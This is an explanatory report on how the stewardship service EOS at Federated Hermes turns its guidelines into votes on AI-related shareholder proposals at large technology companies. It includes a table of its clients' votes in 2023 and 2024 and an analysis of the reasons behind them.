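# How EOS at Federated Hermes has voted on AI shareholder proposals at large technology companies

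## What EOS is and how its recommendations become votes

EOS at Federated Hermes is a stewardship service. It meets company boards on behalf of investors who own the shares, and advises those investors on how to vote at annual meetings. Most of its clients are pension funds and other large institutions, which own shares in far more companies than their own staff could follow.

In recent years, those items have included shareholder proposals about artificial intelligence at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Most of the AI proposals are advisory, so the board need not act even if a majority votes in favour. EOS advises clients on them in confidence and publishes only some of its advice. The rest of the record has to come from the votes that clients disclose, which do not always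 match EOS's advice.

### Owners, clients and assets

EOS is Hermes Equity Ownership Services Limited, a London company. Its sole owner is Federated Hermes Limited, a London fund manager, which is wholly owned by Federated Hermes, Inc., an American asset manager. The British business began in 1983 as manager of the pension funds of BT and the Post Office. It set up EOS in 2004, after pension funds asked for help becoming more active owners. The American group, then called Federated Investors, bought 60% of the British business in 2018 and the BT Pension Scheme's remaining 29.5% in 2021, according to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Stewardship Report 2024* (2025).

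EOS does not manage investments. It reports assets "under advice", which are all the assets its clients have asked it to watch over. Its *North America Vote Guidelines* (2025) put the total at $2.1tn at the end of 2024, while the *Stewardship Report* gives $2.2tn for the same date. *Policy & Context Disclosure* (2026), from EOS at Federated Hermes, gives $2.4tn for a year later. These totals do not measure the votes that follow EOS's advice, because they include corporate bonds and money market holdings, which carry no vote on shareholder proposals, and because EOS advises on votes only for clients who ask for it under a specific mandate. EOS sells voting advice only as an addition to its dialogue with companies, according to its compliance statement under an industry code, *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research & Analysis* (2025).

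Pension plans made up 61% of EOS's client base at the end of 2025. Sovereign wealth funds, foundations, endowments and insurers made up another 15%, and the rest were asset managers, wealth managers and investment consultants. Of the client base, 43% was in continental Europe, 27% in the United Kingdom and 15% in Australia. Only 8% was in the United States, so EOS's advice on American technology companies goes mainly to foreign shareholders.

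Federated Hermes Limited runs its own funds and uses EOS to vote their shares. Under Federated Hermes' *Global Voting Policy & Guidelines* (2026), EOS carries out the votes, but the fund manager keeps the right to vote differently at any time. EOS expects the two to agree except in limited circumstances. In one case from 2024, EOS initially planned to support every director at a company, but an investment team at Federated Hermes Limited wanted to withhold support from one of them. After a review by an EOS director, EOS changed its recommendation to match the team's view.

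EOS also serves the American parent, Federated Hermes, Inc. But in a footnote to its *Public declaration of voting recommendations* (2022), EOS warned that its positions are not necessarily those of the parent or its investment advisory subsidiaries. It attributed this to "different goals, objectives, time horizons, obligations, or other factors". A vote by one of the American group's own funds is therefore not evidence of what EOS recommended.

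### From proposal to ballot

An investor in an American company starts a shareholder proposal by sending the company a short text and asking for a vote on it. Many proposals never reach a vote. The investor may withdraw the proposal if the company offers enough in return, or the company may exclude it under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Barnes and El Moufti (2026), who reviewed the first half of 2026 for EOS, attribute that season's low number of US votes to regulatory changes that led to more withdrawals, negotiated settlements and exclusions. The remaining proposals appear in the proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the meeting, usually with the board's reasons for voting against them.

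The investor can answer the board in public. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Toronto organisation, did so for Alphabet's 2026 meeting over proposal 12, on the board's oversight of AI. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), dated 29 April, urged shareholders to vote for the proposal. Such a notice argues for a vote without asking shareholders to hand over their voting rights.

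By then the proposal is also moving through EOS's system, where Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) works on it first. ISS is a proxy adviser, a company that researches the items on meeting agendas and suggests how to vote. EOS relies on ISS for research on every company that EOS's voting service covers, and for the electronic platform that carries the votes. ISS has a standard policy, called its benchmark, but for EOS's clients it also applies EOS's rules. EOS turns its global and regional guidelines into detailed instructions for about 24 national markets, and ISS uses these to work through each agenda and produce a provisional recommendation. Where the instructions mark a type of proposal as "refer", ISS leaves the recommendation blank and an EOS employee has to fill it in.

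EOS's workload explains the arrangement. It made recommendations for 14,701 meetings in 2024, and in March 2025 it had 30 full-time "engagers", the staff who talk to companies and decide on votes. That is about 490 meetings each. At most companies, then, clients receive ISS's reading of EOS's rules without further review by EOS, unless an item is marked "refer".

Engagers manually review every agenda item at companies on a watchlist. The list consists of about 300 companies with which EOS has a continuing programme of dialogue, plus others that are sensitive or in which clients have large holdings. It covers more than half of voting clients' assets by value. EOS does not name the companies in its compliance statement, but all five technology companies are very likely on the list because they are among the world's largest by market value.

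For a proposal at a watchlist company, the engager reads the proxy statement and annual report, ISS's benchmark research, and EOS's notes on past meetings and votes. The engager judges the proposal against EOS's guidelines and, for AI, its published digital principles. Before recommending a vote against management, the engager also tries to speak to the company to check facts and hear its side. On a shareholder proposal that the board opposes, a vote against management means a vote *for* the proposal. EOS also seeks out the people who file proposals. It may depart from its usual policy because of what it learns from companies and filers.

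An engager who is unsure takes the question to a senior colleague and then, if necessary, to an EOS director. Conflicts of interest that the staff cannot settle go to a committee of senior managers and, if the committee is split, to the chief executive.

EOS then alerts clients by email. Its recommendations are ready eight days before the voting deadline on average, and it may still revise one if it learns new facts or the company makes a good case. Companies do not routinely see the recommendation in advance. When EOS has opposed a company's management, it tries to explain why to the company after the meeting.

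EOS at Federated Hermes leaves the final decision to its clients, each of whom "retains the power to make their own determination", according to its North American guidelines. Most clients follow EOS's standard guidelines, some pay extra for a policy of their own, and any client can enter a different vote on the platform. They can also see ISS's benchmark recommendation next to EOS's. It is not clear how often clients depart from EOS's advice, but the process seems designed on the assumption that they usually won't. EOS has controls to make sure that clients' ballots go in on time, and it treats a missed vote as an error. It counted one in 2024 and five over three years. If a client doesn't change a recommendation, it appears to become that client's vote without further action.

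After the meeting, the company reports the total votes for and against each item to the SEC, usually within four business days. The totals do not show how each shareholder voted. At companies with dual-class shares, where founders' shares carry extra votes, the totals also understate support among ordinary shareholders.

### From "recommendations" to "vote policy"

In early 2026 EOS changed how it describes this service. Its *Voting Report* for HESTA, an Australian pension fund, for the last quarter of 2025 opens with "we made voting recommendations at 557 meetings". The *Voting Report* (2026) for the following quarter instead uses "we implemented your vote policy at 520 meetings", and describes votes as "instructed" rather than "recommended". EOS kept the new wording in its report for the second quarter of 2026. It had also used the old wording for the last quarter of 2025 in its reports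 to London CIV, which pools the pension investments of London boroughs, and to the British Coal Staff Superannuation Scheme.

The same substitution runs through EOS's general publications. In the *Stewardship Report 2024* its list of services included "providing voting recommendations". In the *Policy & Context Disclosure* of April 2026, the otherwise identical sentence has "providing implementation of clients' voting policies". EOS did not make the change everywhere at once. In its *Activities & Outcomes Report 2025* (2026), also from April, one page has figures for a "voting service" and a later one has figures for "voting recommendations". (The two pages disagree on the number of resolutions in 2025 as well. The second repeats the total for 2024, so the first, 131,979, is probably the right one.)

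EOS gives no reason for the change in the *Policy & Context Disclosure* or in its reports to HESTA.

It is hard to tell how much changed in practice, but there are signs that the change was small. A vote policy is a client's written rules for voting, but EOS still largely writes those rules. EOS at Federated Hermes describes its own Global Voting Guidelines as a policy "which is adopted by our proxy-voting clients", and it offers those clients two choices when it revises its policies each year. Its staff still escalate difficult votes and use their judgement on individual companies. For example, EOS reviewed IBM's practices and drew on past conversations with the company before applying clients' policies against a 2026 proposal on bias in IBM's AI models. The overall voting pattern also changed little. Barnes and El Moufti report at least one vote against management at 68% of meetings in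 the first half of 2026, compared with 67% a year earlier.

Up to 2025, the record can be read as what EOS recommended on each proposal. Under the new wording for 2026, EOS says that its clients' policies supported or opposed a proposal. Clients can have different policies, so two of them may have voted differently on the same proposal, with EOS carrying out both instructions.

### What each kind of document can prove

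EOS's reviews of each voting season are the easiest evidence to use, because they often give the direction of a vote and the reason for it. EOS handled 404 US shareholder proposals in the first half of 2026, and clients' policies supported 226 of them, or 56%. The review discusses only a small share of these proposals, and its passage on AI names three American companies, Meta, Walmart and IBM. Because EOS chose the examples, they cannot show how often it backs AI proposals, and no conclusion can be drawn from a particular vote being left out.

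The quarterly reports to clients cover every meeting, but only as totals. HESTA's report for the last quarter of 2025 records that EOS recommended opposing one or more resolutions at 294 meetings. It gives a breakdown by issue but no company names, so a reader cannot identify any AI proposal in it.

A public declaration from EOS would show what it recommended on any proposal the declaration covered. EOS makes few of these declarations because it prefers to press companies in private. Its page of declarations, dated 11 November 2022, lists Chevron, TotalEnergies, Volkswagen, ConocoPhillips and Berkshire Hathaway. All five cases concern climate change or emissions, and none concerns AI. EOS wrote that it planned to update the page as it made further declarations, but no later version has been found.

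The remaining source is the voting records that clients publish item by item. EOS encourages clients to disclose their votes and supplies files for this at no extra cost. Federated Hermes Limited posts its own votes the day after each meeting. These records show how the client voted on each proposal, sometimes with a reason, and they include proposals that EOS leaves out of its reviews. But a client's vote may differ from EOS's recommendation. The client may have overridden EOS or follow its own policy, and some pension funds hold part of their shares through outside managers who vote under different rules. A record that states EOS's recommendation or reproduces its reasoning is good evidence of EOS's position. Matching votes by several clients that use EOS's standard guidelines are reasonable evidence. A single client's vote, with nothing to connect it to EOS's advice, shows only how that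 client voted.

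## How EOS decides whether to support an AI proposal

EOS's digital principles describe what it wants companies to do about AI, and its regional vote guidelines describe when a shareholder proposal deserves support. Neither requires EOS to support or oppose AI proposals, so it decides based on its judgement of the company and the exact request.

### What EOS asks of companies

EOS began raising data privacy and AI with companies in April 2018 and published its first paper on the subject a year later. *Investors' Expectations on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance* (Chow, Frame and colleagues, 2019) proposed six principles: trust, transparency, action, integrity, accountability and safety. Under these principles, companies should tell people when using their data to score or screen them, consider letting users opt out of targeted advertising, build systems that others can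 audit, and put human safety ahead of profit.

The paper offers two ways to examine a company. The first is to check it against a list of legal and financial risks, such as breaches of data protection law, careless data suppliers and cyberattacks. The second is to trace an AI system from its data to its effects and look for bias at each stage. In an example from US lending, a lender that uses postcodes to judge creditworthiness may discriminate by ethnicity, because many neighbourhoods are segregated. Chow and colleagues want companies to be able to explain each step and identify who is responsible for the result.

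*EOS Digital Rights Principles* (2022), published by EOS at Federated Hermes, treats AI as a human rights matter. It builds on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should have a human rights policy, check for harm and help to put it right. On AI, EOS asked companies to disclose what they use algorithms for, explain what the algorithms optimise for, and let users decide whether algorithms shape what they see. It also asked them to put children first and to report how much of their revenue comes from underage users. These requests gave EOS a published basis for judging proposals on child safety and human rights impact assessments.

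The third paper, EOS's *Governance Principles* (2025), now called its Digital Governance Principles, keeps most of the earlier requests and adds much more on how a company should run its AI work. Boards should include directors who understand the technology, and EOS suggests outside audits of AI systems and executive pay tied to digital targets. Companies should also set "no-go areas", uses of technology that they rule out altogether. For example, they should commit never to mislead users into thinking an AI tool is a person. They should also disclose their lobbying on AI regulation.

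EOS also wants companies to track the energy use of their models and hardware, publish detailed figures on water, and consider local harm when choosing data centre sites. For workers, it asks for a "just AI transition", in which companies disclose how many jobs AI displaces and how it affects wages, and show evidence of retraining.

EOS also puts more emphasis on the financial case for responsible AI in its 2025 paper, citing research by the consultancy Bain that found companies with a comprehensive, responsible approach earn twice the return on their AI investment. This is weak evidence that responsible practice raises returns, since well-run companies may simply be better at both.

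Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes (2025) wrote in *Proposals fall as shareholders adjust to market sea-change* that the new principles help guide EOS's voting recommendations. A year later, Barnes and El Moufti described them as "the basis for evaluating such proposals". But EOS may not support a proposal even if it shares the proposal's aim.

### What the vote guidelines say

Under its North American guidelines for 2024, EOS at Federated Hermes weighed five things about a shareholder proposal:

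- whether it fits the aims of EOS's engagement plan, which lists its priorities for dialogue with companies
- what it would add to what the company already does or has promised ("additionality")
- who filed it and why, if known
- how hard the board has tried to talk to the filers
- what good or harm it could do if the company carried it out

In the 2025 edition, EOS at Federated Hermes stopped considering filers' motives and removed a condition that proposals be "filed in good intent". It replaced both with "financial connectivity", the link between the issue and the company's long-term value. On paper, EOS now judges a proposal from a filer whose politics it distrusts by the same criteria as any other, but every filer has to show that the issue matters financially.

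EOS does not explain the change. The 2025 edition is more cautious in other ways. In many places, EOS now "encourages" companies to do what it used to "expect" of them. It also added a footnote that rules out applying any guideline where this would look like an attempt to influence control of a company. Legal caution is therefore a likely reason for the change, though this is unconfirmed.

EOS does not appear to have published a 2026 edition for North America. The nearest equivalent is the voting policy that Federated Hermes issued in May 2026 for its own London fund business. It allows support for a shareholder resolution only if the fund manager reasonably believes the resolution furthers the company's long-term financial interests. This test is close to EOS's 2025 wording, but the policy binds the fund manager, not EOS's other clients.

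In both editions, EOS says it does not expect a board's audit committee to oversee risks beyond financial reporting, and that it may object when a company gives the committee other work. The rule does not mention AI, but it is relevant because some shareholders filed proposals at technology companies in 2024 asking for AI oversight to be added to the audit committee's charter. EOS could want a board to oversee AI and still object to giving that job to the audit committee.

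### Four questions in practice

In explaining its votes, EOS repeatedly considers whether the information would help investors, whether the request serves the company's long-term financial interests, whether the company has already done enough, and whether the request leaves the board enough choice.

The first two usually go together. In 2026 clients' policies supported a proposal asking BP to report on how it decides whether to invest in new oil and gas projects. Barnes and El Moufti call the request "proportionate and useful for investors" because it would show more about costs and risks. Whether a report is useful depends on the company as well as the subject. In 2025 EOS backed a tax transparency report at the drug company Merck & Co, but opposed proposals for country-by-country tax reporting at Canadian banks. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes argue that the banks' reports would not have produced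 robust outcomes or increased shareholder value.

EOS also tries to connect social harms to financial effects. Its article on AI risks to children sets out the long-term financial impact of the topics it raises with companies (EOS at Federated Hermes, 2026). For example, better content moderation should increase trust among parents and policymakers.

The 2026 Walmart vote fits this approach. The proposal asked the retailer to report on its principles for addressing and measuring the effects of AI and automation on its workforce. Clients' policies supported it. EOS asks for much the same disclosure in its 2025 principles, but Barnes and El Moufti give no separate financial reason for the vote. They do give one for supporting another Walmart proposal, on immigration policy: staff turnover is expensive in retail, and Walmart is the largest private employer in the United States. The same argument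 would apply to the AI proposal, although they do not make it.

Under the additionality test, EOS considers whether a company has already done enough, and it may decline to support a request for information that it would otherwise welcome. In 2026 clients' policies opposed every shareholder proposal seeking disclosure from the Norwegian energy company Equinor in areas where EOS thought it already gave investors enough. In 2025 EOS declined to support proposals for an independent check on the emissions targets of three US utilities, PPL, Alliant and Ameren. It found that the companies were working on credible goals and that no suitable assessor existed for the conditions they faced.

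Additionality also seems to have decided EOS's vote at IBM. The proposal asked for a report on IBM's methods for eliminating bias from its AI models, a subject that appears in all three of EOS's papers. But EOS voted against it, based on its review of IBM's practices and its past conversations with the company.

The vote guidelines do not list the remaining question, about the board's freedom to choose, as a factor; the closest they list is the potential harm of carrying out the proposal. Yet EOS often gives prescriptiveness as the reason for its decision. It was central to how EOS judged a group of Canadian proposals in 2025, which asked many companies to commit to the Canadian government's voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI. EOS generally supports the code, but Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes call the request "overly prescriptive" because it required each company to adhere to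 the code, when the board could instead have studied whether doing so was feasible. They add that it was not necessarily in the companies' long-term interests. Their wording implies that EOS recommended voting against the proposals, but they do not state the recommendation.

In 2026 shareholders made a different request of the largest Canadian banks, asking them to report on their use of "human first" AI in high-level decisions, risk assessment and lending. This time clients' policies supported the proposals. Barnes and El Moufti say this was because the requests were broad and the banks had already taken steps to improve disclosure. They also note that EOS wants companies to adopt responsible AI principles but remain free to decide which best practices suit their business.

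### Are the reasons consistent?

The two Canadian decisions are consistent, because promising to follow an outside code commits a company to conduct that its board has not chosen, while a broad report only commits it to describing what it does. It was reasonable for EOS to want boards to study the code first, because a public promise is hard to break, even though the code was voluntary and a company could presumably have withdrawn later.

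EOS can also consider a request for a report too prescriptive. At Equinor, it labelled many of the proposals "overly prescriptive" even though it describes them as seeking disclosure. A long list of required contents can also limit a company's choices. EOS has published no test for when a detailed request becomes prescriptive.

The IBM vote is harder to reconcile with the votes at the Canadian banks, because EOS apparently treated IBM's existing practice as a reason to vote against a report but treated the banks' earlier progress as a reason to vote for one. Both decisions can be right, since EOS's guidelines encourage companies to accept proposals that match the direction they are already taking, and the banks may have had more left to disclose than IBM did. But Barnes and El Moufti do not say which of IBM's practices they relied on, so readers cannot check this.

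EOS's earlier praise for companies does not explain the pattern either. Its 2025 principles cite both IBM's AI ethics board and Walmart's spending on degrees and job credentials for its workers as good practice. Votes under clients' policies then went against the proposal at IBM and for the one at Walmart. The Walmart report would have given investors new information, because training programmes do not show how many jobs AI will displace. By the same logic, the IBM proposal would have done so too, because an ethics board does not show how IBM finds and removes bias in a particular model.

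A defender of EOS's discretion would say that fixed rules would do worse. Proposals with similar titles can ask for very different things, and companies differ in what they already publish. A rule to support every proposal for an AI report would lead clients to vote for redundant work, and someone would still have to decide which proposals were prescriptive under a rule to oppose those. EOS also learns things in private meetings that no rule could take into account. And if a company knows that good practice can lead EOS to oppose an unnecessary proposal, it has a reason to improve before the next one.

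The same private meetings are also grounds for criticizing this approach. A shareholder proposal usually asks for a *public* report, partly to inform investors who were not in the meetings. If EOS is satisfied by what IBM told it privately, that does little for those investors. The guidelines add to this problem because EOS sees less need to support proposals where a board deals constructively with shareholders, so a company that handles meetings well could benefit without disclosing more.

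Discretion also makes EOS's votes hard to predict. The guidelines do not weight the factors, and the cases show that a company's past progress can count for or against a proposal. One of EOS's voting principles is consistency, which is meant to give companies clear guidance, but under the same principle EOS "reserves the right to use our discretion". The newer references to "clients' policies" make its decisions look more rule-based than they are.

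EOS's discretion seems justified on balance, but its explanations seem too thin. Two more sentences on what IBM already disclosed would have answered most of the objection. Outsiders can currently use EOS's principles to predict which subjects it will take seriously, but not how it will vote.

### Votes against directors

EOS can also put pressure on a company without a shareholder proposal, by opposing the election of its directors. In an announcement of its engagement plan that looked back on 2022, EOS wrote that it would consider voting against directors over human rights breaches that companies had not adequately put right.

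The 2024 and 2025 guidelines give two possible grounds. One is enough evidence that a company has caused or contributed to "egregious" harm to human rights and has failed to provide a remedy. The other is a score far below the company's peers on a credible human rights benchmark. EOS then looks for the director most responsible, usually the chair of the board or of the relevant committee.

The benchmark ground could apply to a technology company's digital conduct. In 2024, EOS at Federated Hermes named the Ranking Digital Rights Index, which scores large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression, as one of the benchmarks it might use. The 2025 edition still includes this ground but lists no benchmarks.

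In the first half of 2026, EOS applied clients' human rights voting policy at 15 companies, including Amazon and Meta. Barnes and El Moufti do not identify the harm or the directors in either case, and they do not connect these votes to AI. Amazon also has a vast warehouse and delivery workforce, so the policy's use there may not concern AI. The guidelines name no companies, so they do not show whether EOS opposed Amazon directors on the same grounds in 2023.

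EOS may also vote against a director at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft for reasons unrelated to human rights. It generally opposes responsible directors at companies with dual-class shares unless there is a plan to end the arrangement or good evidence of talks with the shareholders who hold the extra votes. It also generally opposes them when a company ignores a shareholder proposal that won a majority, so an advisory AI proposal would have some force if it passed. EOS now reviews boards' competence on AI as part of its wider assessment of how well they work, but Barnes and El Moufti report no vote against a director for lacking it.

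## Votes at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, shareholders of the five companies voted on 18 proposals about AI. EOS probably recommended voting for 15 of them. It probably opposed the other three, which were a request for an AI committee on Amazon's board and two of the three AI proposals at Microsoft's December 2024 meeting.

The count includes proposals on targeted advertising, ranking algorithms and facial recognition, which rely on AI even when the filers did not use the term. It leaves out proposals on child safety and on where companies build data centres. Apple had no AI proposal in 2023.

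EOS's own account of the period is incomplete. *Investor dissension mounts as temperatures rise* (Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty, 2023), a review of the first half of 2023 for EOS, discusses proposals on targeted advertising at Alphabet and Meta. It says that EOS's Digital Rights Principles informed its recommendations, but does not give the recommendations. Two clients' voting records supply most of the missing information.

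### Two clients' records

The Ireland Strategic Investment Fund, Ireland's sovereign wealth fund, publishes quarterly voting files, including the *Q2 2023 Hermes Voting Disclosure*. Each file lists, by meeting, the items on which the fund voted against management, usually with a short reason. Federated Hermes Limited, the fund manager that owns EOS, publishes its votes at its largest holdings in the same format in its *2023 Significant Votes Disclosure* (2025) and *2024 Significant Votes Disclosure* (2025).

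There is good evidence that the Irish fund was following EOS's advice. The file's title refers to Hermes, and the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund publishes EOS's engagement reports alongside its voting files. The reasons given for opposing executive pay refer to "EOS remuneration principles". In several places the only reason given is "EOS manual override. See analyst note." An investor would be unlikely to describe its own decision that way. The phrase appears to mean that an EOS employee replaced the provisional recommendation that ISS had produced from EOS's rules.

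The votes also match EOS's disclosures. At Amazon in 2023, according to Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty, EOS recommended opposing a director under its human rights policy, supporting reports on tax and on workers' freedom of association, and opposing an analysis of the cost of diversity programmes. The Irish fund voted that way on all four. Federated Hermes Limited and the Irish fund also voted identically at the five meetings of these companies that appear in both sets of records: Amazon in 2023 and 2024, Microsoft in 2023, and Apple and Alphabet in 2024.

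EOS's advice did not always match ISS's. A 2023 proposal at Amazon asked for more disclosure about government requests to the company. Both EOS clients voted for it. ISS recommended voting against it, according to the voting record of Ruffer, a London investment manager that also voted against.

The evidence is thinner for some meetings. Only the Irish fund's votes are available for Meta in both years and for Alphabet in 2023. Microsoft's December 2024 meeting is the least certain of the nine. The only record for it is that of Federated Hermes Limited, which may overrule EOS, and none of the reasons given for that meeting mentions EOS.

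Both clients give item numbers instead of titles, so readers have to match each number to the company's ballot. They also leave out votes that agreed with management, so if a shareholder proposal that the board opposed is missing from a client's list, the client voted against it, and there is no published reason.

### The proposals and the votes

In the table, "ESG risk" means that the clients' records use the stock phrase "promotes better management of ESG opportunities and risks" to describe the proposal. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. A dash means no figure for total support was found.

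| Meeting | Request | EOS clients' vote | Reason given | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 24 May 2023 | Report on customer due diligence | For | ESG risk | – |
| Amazon, 24 May 2023 | Report on customers' use of facial recognition | For | ESG risk | – |
| Meta, 31 May 2023 | Human rights impact assessment of targeted advertising | For | ESG risk | 17% |
| Alphabet, 2 June 2023 | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | For | ESG risk | 19% |
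| Alphabet, 2 June 2023 | More disclosure about algorithms | For | ESG risk | 18% at most |
| Microsoft, 7 December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | For | ESG risk and transparency | 21% |
| Apple, 28 February 2024 | Report on use of AI | For | EOS manual override | About 37% |
| Amazon, 22 May 2024 | Report on customer due diligence | For | ESG risk | – |
| Amazon, 22 May 2024 | Report on customers' use of facial recognition | For | ESG risk | – |
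| Amazon, 22 May 2024 | New board committee on AI | Against | None | About 10% |
| Meta, 29 May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | ESG risk | 16.73% |
| Meta, 29 May 2024 | Human rights impact assessment of targeted advertising | For | ESG risk | – |
| Alphabet, 7 June 2024 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | For | ESG risk | 7.40% |
| Alphabet, 7 June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | ESG risk | About 18% |
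| Alphabet, 7 June 2024 | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | ESG risk | 18.56% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | Against | None | – |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Against | None | – |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sourcing of AI training data | For | Legal, regulatory and reputational risk | – |

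The stock phrase explains very little about the votes. At Amazon in 2023, it was the reason given for all 12 votes the two clients cast in favor of shareholder proposals, including ones on packaging and animal welfare. It seems to be a category that staff choose from a list. Only the reason given for the vote on Microsoft's training data is about AI.

### Surveillance and advertising in 2023

Both of the 2023 proposals at Amazon concerned how customers use its technology. The due diligence proposal asked for an independent report on how Amazon checks whether customers use its surveillance, image recognition and cloud products to violate human rights. The other asked for a study of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, and its risks to privacy and civil rights.

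Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for facial recognition in 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh investment manager, voted against the due diligence report because it thought Amazon was being proactive and did not share the filer's concerns. EOS's clients voted for the report. Investors could reasonably disagree. The suspension does not cover other government agencies or private customers, but a further report is less useful if Amazon already screens them well. EOS has not published its view of Amazon's checks.

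In 2022, EOS wrote to the technology companies, setting out its principles and the issues it considered financially important. Its letter to Alphabet asked for better child safety practices, evidence that the company was following its own content moderation policies, and a civil rights audit that covered racial bias in AI algorithms. Alphabet has since released a third-party civil rights audit. Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty welcomed it and noted that EOS had been among the earliest supporters of shareholder proposals for such audits.

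The targeted advertising proposals, which followed naturally from that letter, asked Alphabet and Meta to examine how their systems for choosing who sees an advertisement affect people's rights. Such systems can discriminate unintentionally, for example by showing a job advertisement mostly to men because men have clicked on similar ones. Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, so a finding of serious harm could also lead to costly changes.

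Trillium Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, filed the algorithm proposal at Alphabet. The firm asked for more figures and explanation about Alphabet's algorithms, such as how they target advertisements and how often they make mistakes, but left the exact contents to management. The proposal therefore closely fit EOS's principles and was hard to criticize as prescriptive.

Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty report that the advertising proposals were among the best supported at the two companies, apart from proposals to give every share one vote. They also mention that the US Surgeon General published a warning about social media and young people's mental health days before the meetings. The warning drew attention to child safety, but it came too late to influence EOS's advice much, because clients would usually have received that advice by then.

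### AI misinformation, and a change of mind at Microsoft

The first vote on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, at any of the five companies was at Microsoft's meeting in December 2023. Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, asked for a yearly report on the risks to Microsoft's business and the public from misinformation that people create or spread with generative AI. The report would also cover what the company was doing about those risks and how well its measures worked. Microsoft's board answered that the company already reported on its efforts. The Ireland Strategic Investment Fund and Federated Hermes Limited both voted for the proposal and gave transparency as an additional reason.

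Arjuna filed nearly the same proposal at Meta and Alphabet for their 2024 meetings. With elections due that year in the United States and many other countries, Arjuna argued that false content could damage democracy and expose the companies to lawsuits and new regulation. Meta's board replied that the requested report was unnecessary because the company already had policies and safeguards for such content, including labels on AI-generated images. The Ireland Strategic Investment Fund supported the proposal at both companies, and Federated Hermes Limited supported it at Alphabet.

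The proposal returned to Microsoft's ballot in December 2024, and Federated Hermes Limited voted against it after supporting it a year earlier. The fund manager gives no reason, but the most likely one is EOS's additionality test, because Microsoft had published its first annual transparency report on responsible AI in May 2024. The report would have been a fair reason to switch if it covered what Arjuna had asked for, especially how well Microsoft's measures worked. Alternatively, the fund manager may have departed from EOS's advice.

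Federated Hermes Limited also voted against a request for a report on the risks of supplying AI tools to oil and gas producers. The vote is somewhat surprising because EOS often supports climate proposals, and there is no published explanation.

### Apple: a decision by EOS staff

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, filed the proposal at Apple through its stock index funds. It asked for a report on how Apple used AI in its business and for any ethical guidelines the company had adopted. The unions were concerned about automated decisions on hiring and dismissal, job losses, and the use of people's work to train AI.

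Apple's board objected that the request was extremely broad and could force the company to reveal its plans to competitors. The objection had some merit, because in early 2024 Apple had announced much less about generative AI than its rivals. But the filers had asked for a general account of how Apple used AI, and a company can describe its rules for using a technology without announcing future products.

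Both clients voted for the report. In the records of the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund and Federated Hermes Limited, the reason is the manual override, which refers to an analyst's note that is not public. The override shows that someone at EOS made a deliberate decision. Its standing instructions had probably produced a different recommendation or none.

About 37% of the votes were for the proposal, by far the highest figure in the table. Apple has one class of shares and no controlling founder, so the result is a fair measure of shareholder opinion.

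### Who should oversee AI?

Two proposals in 2024 concerned how boards oversee AI. EOS's clients voted against the one at Amazon, which asked for a new committee of independent directors to oversee the risks of AI. Amazon's board argued that it and its existing committees already oversaw those risks. Two weeks later, EOS's clients supported a Trillium proposal at Alphabet to amend the charter of the audit and compliance committee so that the committee would clearly be responsible for overseeing AI.

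The Alphabet vote is unexpected, given EOS's reluctance to add to audit committees' work. One explanation is that Alphabet's committee already oversaw much more than most audit committees, including risks to privacy and human rights. Adding AI to its charter would have clarified an existing responsibility. A new committee at Amazon would have required the board to reorganise, which EOS may have considered too prescriptive.

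That distinction is sensible but not very clear, because both proposals specified how a board should divide its work, and both Alphabet's and Amazon's boards said they already had suitable oversight. Prescriptiveness is the most likely reason for the two clients' votes on the Amazon committee, but it is unconfirmed because neither client explains its vote.

### Training data at Microsoft

Federated Hermes Limited voted for the training data proposal at Microsoft in December 2024, and gave a clearer reason for this vote than for the others. The filer asked for a report on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI, how Microsoft reduced those risks, and how it measured success. Federated Hermes Limited wanted to understand "potential legal, regulatory, and reputational risks" from how Microsoft obtained the data.

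The New York Times had sued Microsoft and its partner OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train AI models. Microsoft's board considered the report unnecessary because the company already had policies on privacy, copyright and responsible AI and reported on them. But on this evidence the vote was well founded, because the legal risk was real and shareholders could not easily tell from general policies how much Microsoft might have to pay if courts ruled against it.

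The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that often criticises corporate social programmes, filed the Microsoft proposal. EOS's guidelines still treated filers' motives as a factor at the time, and the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund abstained on a shareholder proposal at PepsiCo in 2023 over "concerns about intent of filer". EOS supported the Microsoft proposal despite the filer's politics, perhaps because the request was close to what EOS's principles ask companies to disclose.

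### What 16.73% means at Meta

Meta's ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of the Class B shares, so no proposal can pass if he votes against it.

The filers of the 2024 misinformation proposal calculated that its 16.73% of all votes equaled 56.3% of independent shareholders' votes, which exclude those of founders and other insiders.

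The calculation assumes that every insider voted against the proposal, so that all the support came from independent shareholders. Of every 100 votes cast, 16.73 were in favour. If these were 56.3% of the independent votes, independent shareholders cast 16.73 ÷ 0.563 = 29.7 votes and insiders cast the other 70.3.

Meta's 2024 proxy statement puts Zuckerberg's share of the voting power at about 61%. That is a share of all possible votes, and many small shareholders do not vote, so his share of the votes cast would be higher. If it was 70.3%, then about 87 of every 100 possible votes were cast. Zuckerberg cast 61 of these, and the other shareholders cast about 26 of their 39, a turnout of 66%.

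A turnout of 66% is believable but could be somewhat low, and the result depends heavily on it. At a turnout of 79%, support among independent shareholders would have been almost exactly half. The filers' claim of a majority is therefore plausible but not certain. It is much safer to say that about half of independent shareholders wanted the report.

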